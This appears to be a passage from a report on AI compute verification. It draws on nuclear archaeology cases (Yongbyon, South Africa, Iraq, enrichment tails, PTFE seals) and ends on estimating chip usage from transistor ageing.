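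Albright's estimate for the second possibility was uncertain mainly because nobody outside North Korea knew how many tonnes of fuel the operators had removed. The isotopes in the samples implied a fairly narrow range of 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium per tonne. The operators' best opportunity to remove fuel was a shutdown in 1989 that lasted between 70 and 100 days. Judging by similar British reactors, 70 days was enough to unload about half of the 50-tonne core. With a second unloading machine, the operators could have removed all of it. The removed fuel therefore contained between 7 and 14 kilograms of plutonium, depending mostly on how many machines North Korea had in 1989.

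Inspectors could have narrowed this down by examining more waste. American satellite photographs showed what looked like two camouflaged waste stores at Yongbyon. Inspectors had visited one in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building under military control, but later information indicated that it also had an underground level. North Korea refused further access, saying that the sites were military and that the IAEA was relying on third-party information. After the agency's board demanded a special inspection in February 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It later suspended its withdrawal, but the inspection did not take place.

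Inspectors had another chance to check the reactor's history by measuring the fuel still in it. Rods that had been there since 1986 should have been more heavily irradiated than rods loaded in 1989, so the IAEA asked to measure a few hundred from known positions when the operators next unloaded the core. In May 1994 the operators began unloading without the agency's safeguards measures, and worked unexpectedly fast. North Korea offered to let inspectors sample the rods in the storage pond, but by then nobody could tell where each rod had been. Fuel at the centre of the core receives several times as much irradiation as fuel near the edge, so a lightly irradiated rod might be a new one from the centre or an old one from the edge. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, says this made it virtually impossible to analyse the core's history.

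The United States and North Korea settled the crisis in October 1994 without establishing how much plutonium North Korea had already separated. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors and fuel oil, and the IAEA would have to wait at least five years to see the suspected waste stores. According to Fischer, the United States in effect decided that it could live with not knowing the amount, but could not accept further separation. Governments negotiating limits on AI training might well make the same choice.

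### Estimating Yongbyon's output from outside

North Korea restarted the reactor in 2003 and has run it on and off since. In *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology* (2021), de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt simulated the reactor and combined the results with public information about when it ran. They estimated total plutonium production up to 2020 at 77.0 ± 9.9 kilograms.

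| Period of operation | Estimated plutonium produced |
|---|---|
| 1986–1994 | 27.6 ± 1.8 kg |
| 2003–2005 | 12.8 ± 2.2 kg |
| 2005–2007 | 12.1 ± 2.0 kg |
| 2013–2015 | 12.1 ± 2.0 kg |
| 2016–2018 | 12.8 ± 2.2 kg |

The errors for the last four periods come from two assumptions, the reactor's maximum power and the share of it achieved over the period. In the low case, the maximum is 20 megawatts of heat and the reactor averages 70% of that, or 14 megawatts. In the high case, it averages 80% of 25 megawatts, or 20 megawatts, which is more than 40% higher. The total error is almost the sum of the errors for the five periods. Treating them as independent, as Wood and colleagues did for the Russian reactors, would give a total of only about ±4.6 kilograms. Adding them seems right, because an analyst who is wrong about the reactor's power in one period is probably wrong in the same direction in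 the others.

The small error for 1986–1994 is surprising, since this is the period in dispute. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt say that each tonne of fuel unloaded in 1994 had released 500 to 700 megawatt-days of energy. That range alone would imply an error of about ±4 kilograms. A range of 600 to 700, which a later study attributes to them, would fit their figure better. They also assume that North Korea unloaded no fuel before 1994. After subtracting losses in processing and the plutonium used in nuclear tests, they estimate a stock of 40.4 ± 8.0 kilograms in 2020. If North Korea unloaded a full core in 1989, which inspectors could not determine in 1992, the estimate rises to 45.7 ± 9.5 kilograms, a difference of about one bomb's worth of plutonium.

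Graphite samples would replace most of the guesswork about power and running time with a measurement. In the simulation, the ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 falls from about 0.25 to 0.022. A 1% error in measuring that ratio changes the plutonium estimate by 0.6 kilograms, whereas a 1% error in a samarium ratio changes it by 5.6 kilograms. These figures leave out errors in the reactor model. If the method were accurate to within 2–3%, which seems realistic for a well-documented graphite reactor, the error would be roughly 2 kilograms instead of 10. This assumes that North Korea hasn't replaced the graphite and lets inspectors confirm the reactor's design.

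Graphite would reveal little about whether the operators changed the fuel in 1989, because it stays in the reactor when they replace the fuel. The waste from reprocessing might reveal more. In *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis*, Jung, Bosse and Göttsche (2025) simulated a tank containing mixed waste from either five or six loads of fuel, then tried to reconstruct the history from eight isotope ratios, each with an assumed error of 5%. Their method starts with a range of plausible values for how heavily the reactor used each load, then finds which values best fit the ratios.

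The method favoured the correct number of loads in both cases. When the researchers started with ranges that were too high, the results clustered at the low end, and a false declaration might produce the same pattern. But when they started with ranges that outsiders already consider realistic, the waste gave almost no new information about most of the individual loads, and it could not show when the operators had removed them. The total plutonium estimate went from 81 ± 3 kilograms to 79 ± 2 or 83 ± 3, depending on which history was true. The starting error of ±3 kilograms is smaller than ±9.9 largely because the researchers let the loads vary independently, so their errors cancel. Simulations supplied both the evidence and the model for interpreting it, and the method still needs a test on real waste from a reactor with a known history.

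Neither estimate covers the years after 2020. In November 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor was probably still operating and was in its seventh irradiation cycle (Arab News, *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon*, 2026). The 2021 estimate covers five cycles, so if the agency counts them the same way, at least one complete cycle is missing from it. At the average performance that de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt assume, each further year of operation adds 5.6 kilograms. North Korea also enriches uranium, which these figures exclude. Inspectors have had no access to the country since 2009, and the IAEA relies on satellite images and open sources (The Korea Times, *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete*, 2026).

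### South Africa opened its books

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA its first report that autumn. It had built six nuclear bombs and recently dismantled them, though President F. W. de Klerk did not reveal this until March 1993. The highly enriched uranium for the bombs came from a pilot plant that had run, with one long interruption, from the 1970s until 1990.

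The inspectors had to find out whether the plant had made more enriched uranium than South Africa declared. They used its operating and accounting records to draw up a balance of uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. The uranium-235 that went into the plant should equal the amount in the product, the leftover uranium and any losses. At first the amounts did not match, so some material might have been undeclared. The inspectors reexamined the records in more detail, with help from people who had run the plant. They eventually concluded that, given the normal uncertainties in such data, the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the declaration. The size of the gap in kilograms is hard to determine because the IAEA keeps the details of states' inventories confidential.

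The government's cooperation helped a great deal. It invited inspectors to go anywhere at any time, within reason. It had destroyed many weapon design documents, but the production records survived. When a number looked wrong, the inspectors could ask the person who had written it down. At about the same time, the same agency found an inconsistency in North Korea, but there it got few records and no access to the sites it most wanted to see.

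The result still depended heavily on records that South Africa had written itself. The country had also given up its bombs and wanted others to believe it, so it is not surprising that checking went well. The case shows that inspectors can confirm an honest declaration even if the first calculation does not add up, but it is much weaker evidence that the same approach would expose a carefully falsified one.

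### Iraq's missing growth media

After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological weapons and set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to check that it had. Iraq said it had done only a small amount of defensive research. Without finding any biological weapons, inspectors showed that Iraq was lying.

Producing bacteria in bulk requires powdered nutrients called growth media. UNSCOM learned from foreign suppliers and their governments that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes, most of it in 1988. Iraq said the powder was for diagnostic tests in hospitals. But its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the shipments would have lasted them about two centuries. Much of the powder had also arrived in drums of 25 kilograms or more, whereas hospitals buy small containers because growth media spoil after opening. When inspectors added up what was left,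 about 17 tonnes were missing.

UNSCOM presented these findings to the Security Council in the spring of 1995. In July, Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents in bulk but denied putting them into weapons. In August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents, and handed over a large collection of documents.

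The balance worked because the import figures came from sellers' records, which Iraq did not control, and because legitimate demand was tiny and easy to estimate. AI chips lack the second advantage, since ordinary businesses buy them in enormous numbers and a large purchase is not suspicious in itself. The balance showed that Iraq's official account was false, but it could not show how much agent Iraq had made, because some of the missing powder might have spoiled or never been used. The details came from Iraq's own admissions and documents.

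### When states audit themselves

Even an honest state's records may not match the material it holds, and the United States and Britain have not managed to reconcile their own. An inventory difference is the gap between the material that should exist according to the records and the material found. Wood and colleagues report an American inventory difference of 2.4 tonnes of plutonium, against a stock of 95.4 tonnes, and a British one of 0.29 tonnes, against 7.6 tonnes. At the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms for a bomb, these correspond to about 300 and 36 bombs.

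The American explanation is that the early programme lacked modern systems for managing nuclear material and had no computers to help with the accounts. Britain blamed poor and incomplete records, some of them possibly missing, and early errors in measurement and sampling. A separate British review of highly enriched uranium found 0.22 tonnes less than expected and gave similar reasons.

These explanations are plausible, though the governments that offered them had obvious reasons to prefer them to theft. Small errors repeated over decades can easily produce gaps of this size. The American gap is about 2.5% of the stock and the British gap about 4%, not far from the likely error of a GIRM estimate. The American gap also shrank by 0.4 tonnes between official reports in 1996 and 2012, so better accounting can remove part of a gap.

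An inventory difference also combines several errors. The records may overstate how much plutonium the reactors made, or understate how much went into waste or nuclear tests. Wood and colleagues warn that the difference is generally meaningful only if the production estimate is accurate. Measurements of old reactors could help locate the error, but they could not show what happened to the plutonium after it left the reactor.

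Both governments had full access to their own plants, staff and surviving files. A rival using the same records is unlikely to produce a more accurate account, so a treaty that treated every gap of a few per cent as a violation would lead to accusations against honest states. But a state that knows its rival will tolerate such gaps can hide material inside them. The temptation is greatest for large programmes, because 2.5% of a 95-tonne stock is 2.4 tonnes, whereas 2.5% of North Korea's estimated production is about 2 kilograms.

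### Reconstructing a history from logbooks

*Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology* (Reistad, Glaser and colleagues, 2022) proposes reconstructing a reactor's history from its operating records when physical samples are unavailable, too expensive or politically unacceptable. North Korea provided material for such a reconstruction in 2008, when it handed over 18,000 pages of records to support its plutonium declaration. Little is publicly known about the outcome.

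Reistad and colleagues tested their approach on JEEP II, a small Norwegian research reactor that ran from 1966 to 2018. Most of the records had survived, including logbooks that the operators wrote by hand throughout the reactor's life. Pen recorders had also traced sensor readings continuously on paper charts, using about 700 metres of paper in a typical year. Digital recorders gradually replaced them from the early 2000s. Only about 75 rolls of the charts remained, covering 2008 to 2013. A staff member with long experience of running the reactor helped the researchers find and interpret the data.

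The researchers compared two measurements from a week in early 2010. A paper chart recorded the temperature difference between the water entering and leaving the core, which depends on the reactor's heat output. A digital file recorded the current in radiation detectors around the reactor tank, which rises and falls with the rate of fission. Both showed six shutdowns on the Saturday. The researchers calculated that the reactor had produced 66.9% of its maximum output over the whole week, or 9.36 megawatt-days of heat. In a reactor suited to making plutonium, analysts could add up the energy this way between one refuelling and the next, then calculate how much plutonium had built up in the fuel.

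Someone forging such a history would have to invent records of two different physical quantities, one on paper and one in a computer file, that agreed from minute to minute and matched the handwritten log. A good simulation could presumably supply the numbers. If a laboratory examined the paper records, the ink would probably be more useful than the paper, because paper is hard to date and a forger could use old stock. The Norwegian test was also an easy one, because it covered one week out of 52 years at a civilian reactor whose owner was helping.

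To protect the digital detector file against later tampering, Reistad and colleagues published its cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can calculate from a file and that changes if even one character of the file does. Future analysts can use the hash to check whether the file has changed since July 2021. It cannot show that the file was accurate then, because a forged file can be hashed too. Data-centre operators could publish hashes of their power and job logs today without revealing the contents. Years later, an inspector could at least confirm that nobody had rewritten the logs after learning what a treaty would require.

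## Why is past uranium enrichment harder to reconstruct than past plutonium production?

The world has more than twice as much highly enriched uranium as separated plutonium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of nuclear experts based at Princeton University, estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that there were about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. The estimate excludes uranium that had already been in a reactor.

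Analysts have a method for reconstructing past plutonium production that gave a very accurate result when tested at Trawsfynydd. They have proposed several methods for uranium enrichment, but none has had a comparable test at a real plant. The reasons for this difference are relevant to AI because an enrichment plant has more in common with a data centre than a reactor does.

### How a plant separates isotopes

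Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. Ordinary power reactors need fuel with 3–5%, and weapons-grade uranium has about 90% or more. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so plants separate them by mass. They convert the uranium to uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive gas, and pass it through a long series of machines called a cascade.

In a gaseous diffusion plant, compressors push a gaseous uranium compound through porous barriers, and molecules containing the lighter uranium isotope get through slightly faster. *Nuclear Archaeology for Gaseous Diffusion Enrichment Plants* (Philippe and Glaser, 2014) describes the French military plant at Pierrelatte, where each stage separated the isotopes by only about 0.2% and early designs called for some 2,500 stages. The last diffusion plants closed in 2013. Centrifuges, which spin the gas, separate the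 isotopes much more at each stage, and the most modern ones need tens of stages.

An enrichment plant separates the uranium it receives (the feed) into enriched uranium (the product) and a remainder with less uranium-235 than the feed (the tails). Fetter calculated that a tonne of tails containing 0.2% uranium-235 could have come from making either 5.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium or 220 kilograms of 3% reactor fuel.

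Engineers measure a plant's enrichment work in separative work units, which depend on the amounts and enrichments of the feed, product and tails but not on the type of machine. With tails at 0.2%, making one kilogram of 93% uranium takes about 235 units and 182 kilograms of natural uranium. The plant could instead use the same 235 units to make about 36 kilograms of 4% reactor fuel. Separative work resembles compute in that the owner can use the same machines for sensitive or ordinary purposes, and an outsider who knows only the total doesn't know how much went to each.

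A reactor leaves a better record than an enrichment plant because its neutrons permanently change atoms in the graphite. Enrichment sorts uranium atoms without changing them, and the uranium gas then leaves the plant. Uranium is only weakly radioactive, so it does little to the pipes. Inspectors can count the stages to see whether a plant could make weapons-grade uranium in its present layout. But Fetter warned that operators could convert a plant that makes a little highly enriched uranium into one that makes a lot of reactor fuel, or the reverse, perhaps without anyone noticing, so he looked for evidence in the waste.

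### A third isotope in the tails

Natural uranium also contains about 55 atoms of uranium-234 per million. Without it, the tails would contain no information about the product. Mixing streams of different enrichment wastes separative work, so designers match the enrichment of the depleted gas returning from each stage to that of the gas it joins. If there were only two isotopes, matching the concentration of one would also match the other, and a plant making bomb material could leave the same tails as one making reactor fuel.

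Uranium-234 makes a perfect match impossible. It is lighter than uranium-235, and each stage separates it from uranium-238 about a third more strongly than it separates uranium-235. The gas returning from the upper stages therefore has less uranium-234 than the gas it joins, and the shortfall grows with the number of stages above the point where feed enters. Producing weapons-grade uranium takes more of those stages, so the tails contain less uranium-234. The table gives the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 in the tails, calculated from Fetter's figures.

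| Enrichment of product | Ratio in tails with 0.2% uranium-235 | Ratio in tails with 0.3% uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 278 | 217 |
| 4% | 285 | 221 |
| 20% | 307 | 234 |
| 90% | 312 | 238 |

Fetter estimated that the isotope ratio in the tails differs by 10–12% between highly enriched and low-enriched product. That figure is right for tails with 0.2% uranium-235, but the difference is only 8–9% for tails with 0.3%. Laboratories can measure such ratios to within 0.1% or better, so either difference should be easy to detect. However, most of the change in the ratio happens at low enrichments. Above 40%, the sensitivity factor is less than 0.01, and a 1% error in the ratio is larger than the whole difference between 40% and 90% product.

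A bigger difficulty is that the amount of uranium-234 in natural uranium varies. This isotope forms when uranium-238 decays through thorium and protactinium, and groundwater can carry away some of the thorium and protactinium before it decays into uranium. Sharp (2013), in *Applications and Limitations of Nuclear Archaeology in Uranium Enrichment Plants*, compares two published ranges. The wider one, 50 to 59 atoms per million, has a spread of 18%, which is more than the difference inspectors are looking for. The narrower one, 51 to 54, has a spread of 6%.

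Sharp simulated 5,000 sets of tails from plants enriching uranium to either 4% (reactor fuel) or 93% (weapons-grade), then tried to identify the product without knowing the feed. He classified every case correctly when he assumed a narrow range of possible feed compositions, but with a wider range he mistook about a quarter of each product for the other. Inspectors can avoid such mistakes if they have a sample of the feed or the product. However, the feed may be hard to identify because a plant can draw on many mines; South Africa had more than twenty in 1980.

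Even when the feed is known, it is easier to find out what kind of uranium a plant made than how much. Sharp calculates that measuring the tails to within 0.1% gives the amount of product per tonne of tails to within 1% for uranium enriched to 4%, but only to within 13% for uranium enriched to 90%.

Sharp also proposes a test based on the mass of tails produced in a year. If the tails contain 0.2% uranium-235, a plant with a capacity of 15,000 separative work units a year, about the size of South Africa's, leaves nearly 15 tonnes of tails when it enriches uranium to 4% for fuel and about 11.5 tonnes when it enriches to 93%. Hiding some of the tails would only make the plant look more like it had produced weapons-grade uranium. But inspectors would need to know the capacity to within about 10% and the mass to within about 5%, and he thinks it is probably impossible to establish the capacity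 that well from evidence nobody could falsify.

### Hidden and recycled tails

A state could hide all the tails from a secret production campaign. Connick, Hirst and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction*, call this trivially easy, whereas Fetter thought it would be a large task. Both can be right, because the difficulty depends on the size of the programme. Making 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, leaves about 4.5 tonnes of tails, which would fit in a single storage tank. Fetter estimated that concealing a tenth of American production would mean hiding 100,000 tonnes. His own ratio of product to tails gives a figure closer to 20,000 tonnes, but even that would require moving many metal cylinders unnoticed.

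Inspectors might also notice if tails from a particular period were missing. Uranium-235 decays very slowly into protactinium-231, so they can measure the protactinium in a tank to estimate roughly when the tails left the cascade. Sharp estimates that inspectors could date the average contents of a tank from a twenty-year-old programme to within about a week. If a whole year's tails were missing, the operators would have to explain why and change their feed and electricity records to match.

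Removing a little from every year would be harder to detect. A state could also disguise the tails from making weapons-grade uranium by mixing in half their quantity of tails from making 1% uranium. The mixture would look like tails from making 4% fuel, though there would be 50% too much of it and its apparent age might not fit the records. All the dating arguments assume that inspectors can take a sample containing both the uranium and its decay products, and Sharp cautions that this may be far from simple.

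For ordinary commercial and military reasons, the largest programmes have already destroyed much of the evidence. At Paducah in Kentucky, operators fed more than half of the relevant tails back into the plant to extract more uranium-235. Manufacturers have turned other tails into ammunition. In 2008 the United States finished two plants to convert the remaining half a million tonnes into a more stable oxide. Conversion preserves the proportions of uranium isotopes but will probably make the material very difficult to date. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes new opportunities to reuse the thousands of cylinders accumulated at Paducah and Portsmouth, another American diffusion plant. Sharp recommended measuring tails before re-enriching them, since nobody can recover the information afterwards.

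### The uncertainty in Russian production

In 2014, Wood and colleagues reported that the best estimate of Russia's production of highly enriched uranium was 1,250 tonnes, with an uncertainty of about 120 tonnes. Connick and colleagues equate an uncertainty of this size to about 5,000 nuclear weapons. Pavel Podvig, a researcher outside government, made the estimate by reconstructing how much separative work the Soviet plants had done and what they had used it for.

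The total amount of work is by far the largest source of error. Podvig put it at 400 million units, give or take 5%, and that 5% alone corresponds to 100 tonnes of uranium. He also had to estimate how much work went into reactor fuel and other products, and how much uranium-235 remained in the tails. Wood and colleagues calculate that perfect information about either of these two quantities would remove only about 10 tonnes of the uncertainty.

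Uranium-234 in the tails could help analysts divide the total enrichment work between reactor fuel and weapons material, but in Russia the total is in doubt. Knowing the total to within 1% would be much more useful, and would reduce the error to about 45 tonnes. Inspectors could estimate the total by weighing the tails, but only if most of them still existed.

More recent figures don't show clearly whether the uncertainty has fallen. *Russia's use and stockpiles of highly enriched uranium pose significant nuclear risks* (2017) cites IPFM's estimate of about 680 tonnes for Russia's stock, compared with 737 tonnes in the 2014 review. Wood and colleagues mention an unpublished error estimate by Podvig of close to 45 tonnes, but Connick and colleagues still cited 120 tonnes in 2021. Official data on the weapons themselves have become scarcer. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute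 (SIPRI) notes that the expiry of the New START treaty in February 2026 ended one source of figures on American and Russian deployments.

Good records can be much more accurate than any of these methods. The American inventory difference for highly enriched uranium is 3.2 tonnes in a stock of about 740 tonnes, or 0.4%, compared with 2.5% for plutonium. The owner of an enrichment plant can apparently account for its uranium quite well, but outsiders, who may not trust the owner's records, have little other evidence.

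### Residues inside the machines

PNNL's first study of nuclear archaeology covered uranium as well as plutonium but, according to Wood and colleagues, found "no readily exploitable signatures" for enrichment. The laboratory focused on plutonium and did not return to uranium in earnest for about twenty years.

It then examined the thin layer of corrosion that uranium hexafluoride leaves on metal. The isotopes in this layer might show the average enrichment of the gas, and its thickness might show how long the metal was exposed. Different depths might also preserve traces of separate production campaigns. In one test, the researchers exposed a sample to two batches of depleted uranium in turn and could tell the two apart deeper in the layer. But Wood and colleagues warn that the layer may become saturated, after which further production would add little or nothing to it. Connick and colleagues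 object that unknown temperatures and humidity also affect the layer.

Diffusion plants, which made 57% of the world's highly enriched uranium, contain much larger deposits. Damp air that leaks in reacts with the gas to form solid particles, which the porous barriers trap. At Pierrelatte, about three tonnes of uranium remained in the equipment even after chemical cleaning. Philippe and Glaser suggest that the isotopes in a single barrier tube would show quite accurately where in the cascade the tube had been. With enough tubes, analysts could work out the shape of the whole cascade.

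The mass of uranium deposited in a tube is a poor guide to production because it depends on how much air leaked in as well as how much uranium passed through. Using the higher of two reported limits on air leakage, Philippe and Glaser calculated that each tube should collect 0.13 milligrams of one uranium compound a year. Tubes taken out of the plant had collected between 40 and 80 milligrams a year, at least 300 times as much. The record at Pierrelatte is also incomplete, because after about two and a half years the operators replaced every barrier in the section that enriched uranium to 2% and buried about five million tubes on the site.

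Philippe and Glaser estimated Pierrelatte's total output from published engineering data. They calculated that the final section could make about 580 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. They assumed it had run for about 205,000 hours, because some of its first compressors had reached 200,000 hours by 1995. This gave a total of 14 ± 2 tonnes, whereas the earlier estimate was 35 ± 5 tonnes. The two ranges don't overlap, even though much about the plant is public. Both estimates depend on assumptions about how the operators ran it.

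### Radiation damage in plastic seals

Connick and colleagues proposed looking for traces in pipe seals, which can be made of PTFE (Teflon). As the gas flows past, some of its uranium atoms decay and emit alpha particles, which travel about 20 micrometres into the plastic and break its long molecules into shorter ones. The shorter molecules form crystals more readily, so when a laboratory melts a damaged piece of PTFE and lets it cool, it gives off more heat as it solidifies than an undamaged piece would. A calorimeter can measure the difference.

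Uranium-234 makes up only about 1% of weapons-grade uranium but emits roughly 97% of its alpha particles. Enrichment concentrates it along with uranium-235, so a year of exposure to weapons-grade gas damages a seal much more than a year of exposure to reactor-grade gas.

To test the idea, the researchers used an accelerator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to fire helium ions into small discs of commercial PTFE film. They measured twelve discs at each of four exposures, ranging from 10^8 to 10^11 ions per square centimetre, and twenty unirradiated discs. From the results they estimated how much heat the plastic would release after a year next to gas of different enrichments in a pipe five centimetres wide. The doses in the table come from putting their uranium-234 estimates into their formula. A kilogray is a thousand joules of absorbed energy per kilogram.

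| One year's exposure | Approximate dose | Heat released on solidifying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.9 J/g |
| Gas at 5% enrichment | 0.4 kilograys | 20.5 J/g |
| Gas at 20% enrichment | 1.7 kilograys | 22.9 J/g |
| Gas at 90% enrichment | 9 kilograys | 27.3 J/g |

The paper quotes a single dose of 1.6 kilograys, which by its formula corresponds to the 20% case. The differences in heat were statistically clear, but the values for the three enrichments come from a fitted curve, not from discs given the exact doses for those enrichments.

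A single seal can't show whether a plant made a little highly enriched uranium or a lot of reactor fuel. The researchers calculate that a plant would have to make about 280 times as much uranium enriched to 5% as uranium enriched to 90% to give the seal the same exposure. Inspectors might notice if that much reactor fuel was unaccounted for. Seals from other points in the cascade, where the enrichment was different, could also help inspectors tell which the plant made.

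The starting state of the plastic varies, but undamaged plastic deeper in the same seal can be used to correct for this. In unirradiated film, the heat release depended on which part of the sheet a disc came from, so the team had to cut its main samples from a strip less than four centimetres wide. In a seal, plastic more than about 20 micrometres below the surface has the same manufacturing history as the surface but no alpha damage. The researchers cut slices about one micrometre thick from irradiated PTFE and measured them with a faster calorimeter. The damaged layer released around 30 joules per gram and the material beneath it around 12. Both figures are lower than they would be in the table because the slices cooled much faster. The depth profile could also expose tampering, since an accelerator beam damages the plastic in a different pattern from a gas that emits particles in every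 direction.

The experiment did not use uranium hexafluoride or seals from a real plant. Years of heat, pressure and contact with a corrosive gas might change PTFE in ways that helium ions do not. Uranium that sticks to a seal could also be a problem, because it would keep irradiating the plastic after production stopped. By the paper's formula, a deposit as heavy as those on the Pierrelatte barriers, 10 to 20 grams per square metre, would irradiate a seal about as strongly as the gas does. Seals in a centrifuge plant would presumably collect far less, but a deposit that irradiated a seal one-twentieth as strongly as the gas would still add as much radiation over twenty years as a year of production.

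Connick and colleagues claim that their method could detect the production of less than one weapon's worth of uranium, but this depends on knowing the plant well. The radiation dose in a seal depends on the gas's density and enrichment and on how long the gas was in the pipe. To convert that dose into kilograms of uranium, an analyst also needs to know how fast the gas flowed, how the plant was arranged and when the operators installed the seal.

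### Seven properties of a good trace

Graphite and enrichment plants suggest seven properties to look for in any physical trace of past activity:

- **It accumulates.** Each period of activity adds to the trace, so that a later measurement covers all of them.
- **It lasts.** The trace does not fade after the activity stops.
- **It starts from a known state.** The analyst knows what the material was like before the activity began, or can find out.
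- **It scales with the activity of interest.** More activity leaves a measurably larger trace over the whole range that matters.
- **It has no other cause.** Nothing else adds to the trace, as nitrogen does to the carbon-14 in a reactor.
- **It stays with the equipment.** Tails do not, which is why a state can hide, sell or recycle them.
- **It is hard to alter.** Someone who wants to deceive inspectors cannot easily produce a convincing false trace.

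| Property | Isotope ratios in graphite | Deposits and seals in enrichment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulates | Yes | Yes, but corrosion layers may saturate |
| Lasts | Yes, if the isotopes are stable | Mostly, unless staff clean the equipment |
| Known starting state | Yes, natural ratios | Deposits start from nothing; PTFE varies but has undamaged plastic beneath |
| Scales with activity | Yes, within a range that depends on the element | Poorly for the mass of deposits; untested in real seals |
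| No other cause | Nearly, though making tritium also uses neutrons | No, because air leaks and leftover uranium contribute |
| Stays with equipment | Yes, for the reactor's life | Not reliably, since operators replace parts |
| Hard to alter | Yes, especially with several elements | Possibly, if the depth profile works in practice |

If the starting state varies, an analyst can look for an unexposed part of the same object, as with PTFE. If something else contributes to the trace, a second measurement may separate the causes. A replaced seal is much harder to deal with, because the owner controls both the old seal and the records of when the operators removed it, and inspectors would need one or the other.

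## Can wear in a chip show how long it was used?

A chip wears slightly as it runs, so its transistors switch more slowly and its wires conduct less well. The owner cannot undo most of this damage without replacing the chip. Wear is therefore the closest counterpart in a data centre to the isotope ratios in a reactor's graphite. But wear grows much more slowly than running time, and every chip starts from a slightly different state.

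### How chips age

A transistor is a switch controlled by the voltage on its gate, a terminal separated from the rest of the transistor by a thin insulating layer called the gate oxide. The voltage that turns the switch on is called the threshold voltage. As it rises with use, the transistor carries less current and switches more slowly. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (Babu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews four mechanisms that wear chips out.

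Bias temperature instability (BTI) happens while there is a voltage on the gate, even if the transistor never switches. Electric charge lodges in the oxide, chemical bonds break at its edge, and the threshold rises. When the voltage is removed, some of the charge escapes and the threshold falls partway back. This recovery begins immediately (Singh 2018, *Compact Degradation Sensors for Monitoring NBTI and Oxide Degradation*), so an instrument that interrupts the voltage has to take its reading very quickly. Engineers often measure BTI with a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates with a signal circulating through it. Its frequency falls as the transistors slow down.

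Hot-carrier injection happens when electrons crossing the transistor gain enough energy to enter the oxide or damage its boundary with the silicon. Like BTI, it raises the threshold voltage, but the change is permanent. It occurs mainly while transistors are switching, so it should track the amount of computing more closely than BTI does.

The other two mechanisms are more useful for predicting failures than for measuring past use. In oxide breakdown, defects accumulate until they form a conducting path through the gate oxide. Leakage current rises and the transistor eventually fails. In electromigration, the current pushes metal atoms along the chip's wires. This leaves gaps in some places and lumps in others, and raises the wires' resistance. Switching the chip off repairs little of either kind of damage. Engineers usually model both by the expected time to failure. According to Babu and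 colleagues' figures, halving the current density in a copper wire makes it last two to four times as long. But individual failures happen at random times, so a chip that still works could be almost any age.

### Converting wear into time

The usual model for the threshold shift caused by BTI is:

shift = B × V^γ × exp(−Ea/kT) × t^n

Here V is the gate voltage, T the absolute temperature, t the time under stress and k Boltzmann's constant. B, γ, Ea and n depend on the mechanism and the manufacturing process. Hot-carrier injection follows a similar power law in time. Babu and colleagues give n as 0.17 for BTI and between 0.3 and 0.7 for hot-carrier injection. For BTI, they multiply the shift by the share of time under stress, raised to the power 0.35. A transistor under stress half the time therefore shifts about 78% as much as one under constant stress.

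If voltage and temperature stay constant, the sensitivity factor for time is n. To calculate the time from the shift, the analyst raises the shift to the power 1/n. If n is 0.2, a shift measured 10% too high gives a time 1.1^5, or about 1.61, times the true value.

| Time exponent n | Extra shift when running time doubles | Error in time if the shift is 10% too high | Error in time if the shift is 10% too low |
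|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 (BTI) | 13% | +75% | −46% |
| 0.2 | 15% | +61% | −41% |
| 0.3 (hot carriers, low value) | 23% | +37% | −30% |
| 0.7 (hot carriers, high value) | 62% | +15% | −14% |

The reference run took 146 days. If n is 0.2 and the shift is off by up to 10% in either direction, an analyst might estimate anything from 86 to 235 days. Even if the analyst knew the number of chips and their utilisation exactly, that range would put the run's compute between 3×10^26 and 8×10^26 FLOP.

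Most of the shift also happens early. With n at 0.17, a chip's first day of use produces more than a third of the shift it will have after a year, while the fourth year adds only 5% to the shift from the first three. A 146-day run on a chip that has already worked for three years adds about 2% to its existing shift. If ageing had slowed the chip's oscillators by 2% in total, the run would have slowed them by only about 0.04%.

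### Sensors built into chips

Some chips contain a circuit for measuring their own ageing, often called a silicon odometer. It compares two ring oscillators, one that runs for long periods and one that is switched on only for measurements. Temperature and voltage at the time of measurement affect both in the same way, so the difference between them shows the effect of ageing. *Silicon odometer* (2007) describes an early version on a test chip, which could resolve delays 50 times smaller than earlier techniques could.

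*An All-In-One Silicon Odometer for Separately Monitoring HCI, BTI, and TDDB* describes a later test chip with one oscillator that aged from both BTI and hot carriers and another that aged only from BTI. Comparing them isolates the hot-carrier damage. A sensor like this would suit verification better than an ordinary odometer, because hot-carrier damage is permanent and has a larger time exponent than BTI.

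*Recycled IC Detection through Aging Sensor* (Rossi, Tenentes and colleagues, 2018) simulated a sensor with a much bigger signal. It measures how long a circuit's power supply takes to discharge when the circuit goes to sleep. This time more than tripled after one month of use and rose more than sevenfold after a year. Because the change is so large, an analyst could use a fairly rough estimate of the discharge time when the chip was new. However, between one month and one year, the signal grew only about 2.3 times while the period of use grew twelvefold, which implies a sensitivity factor of about a third.

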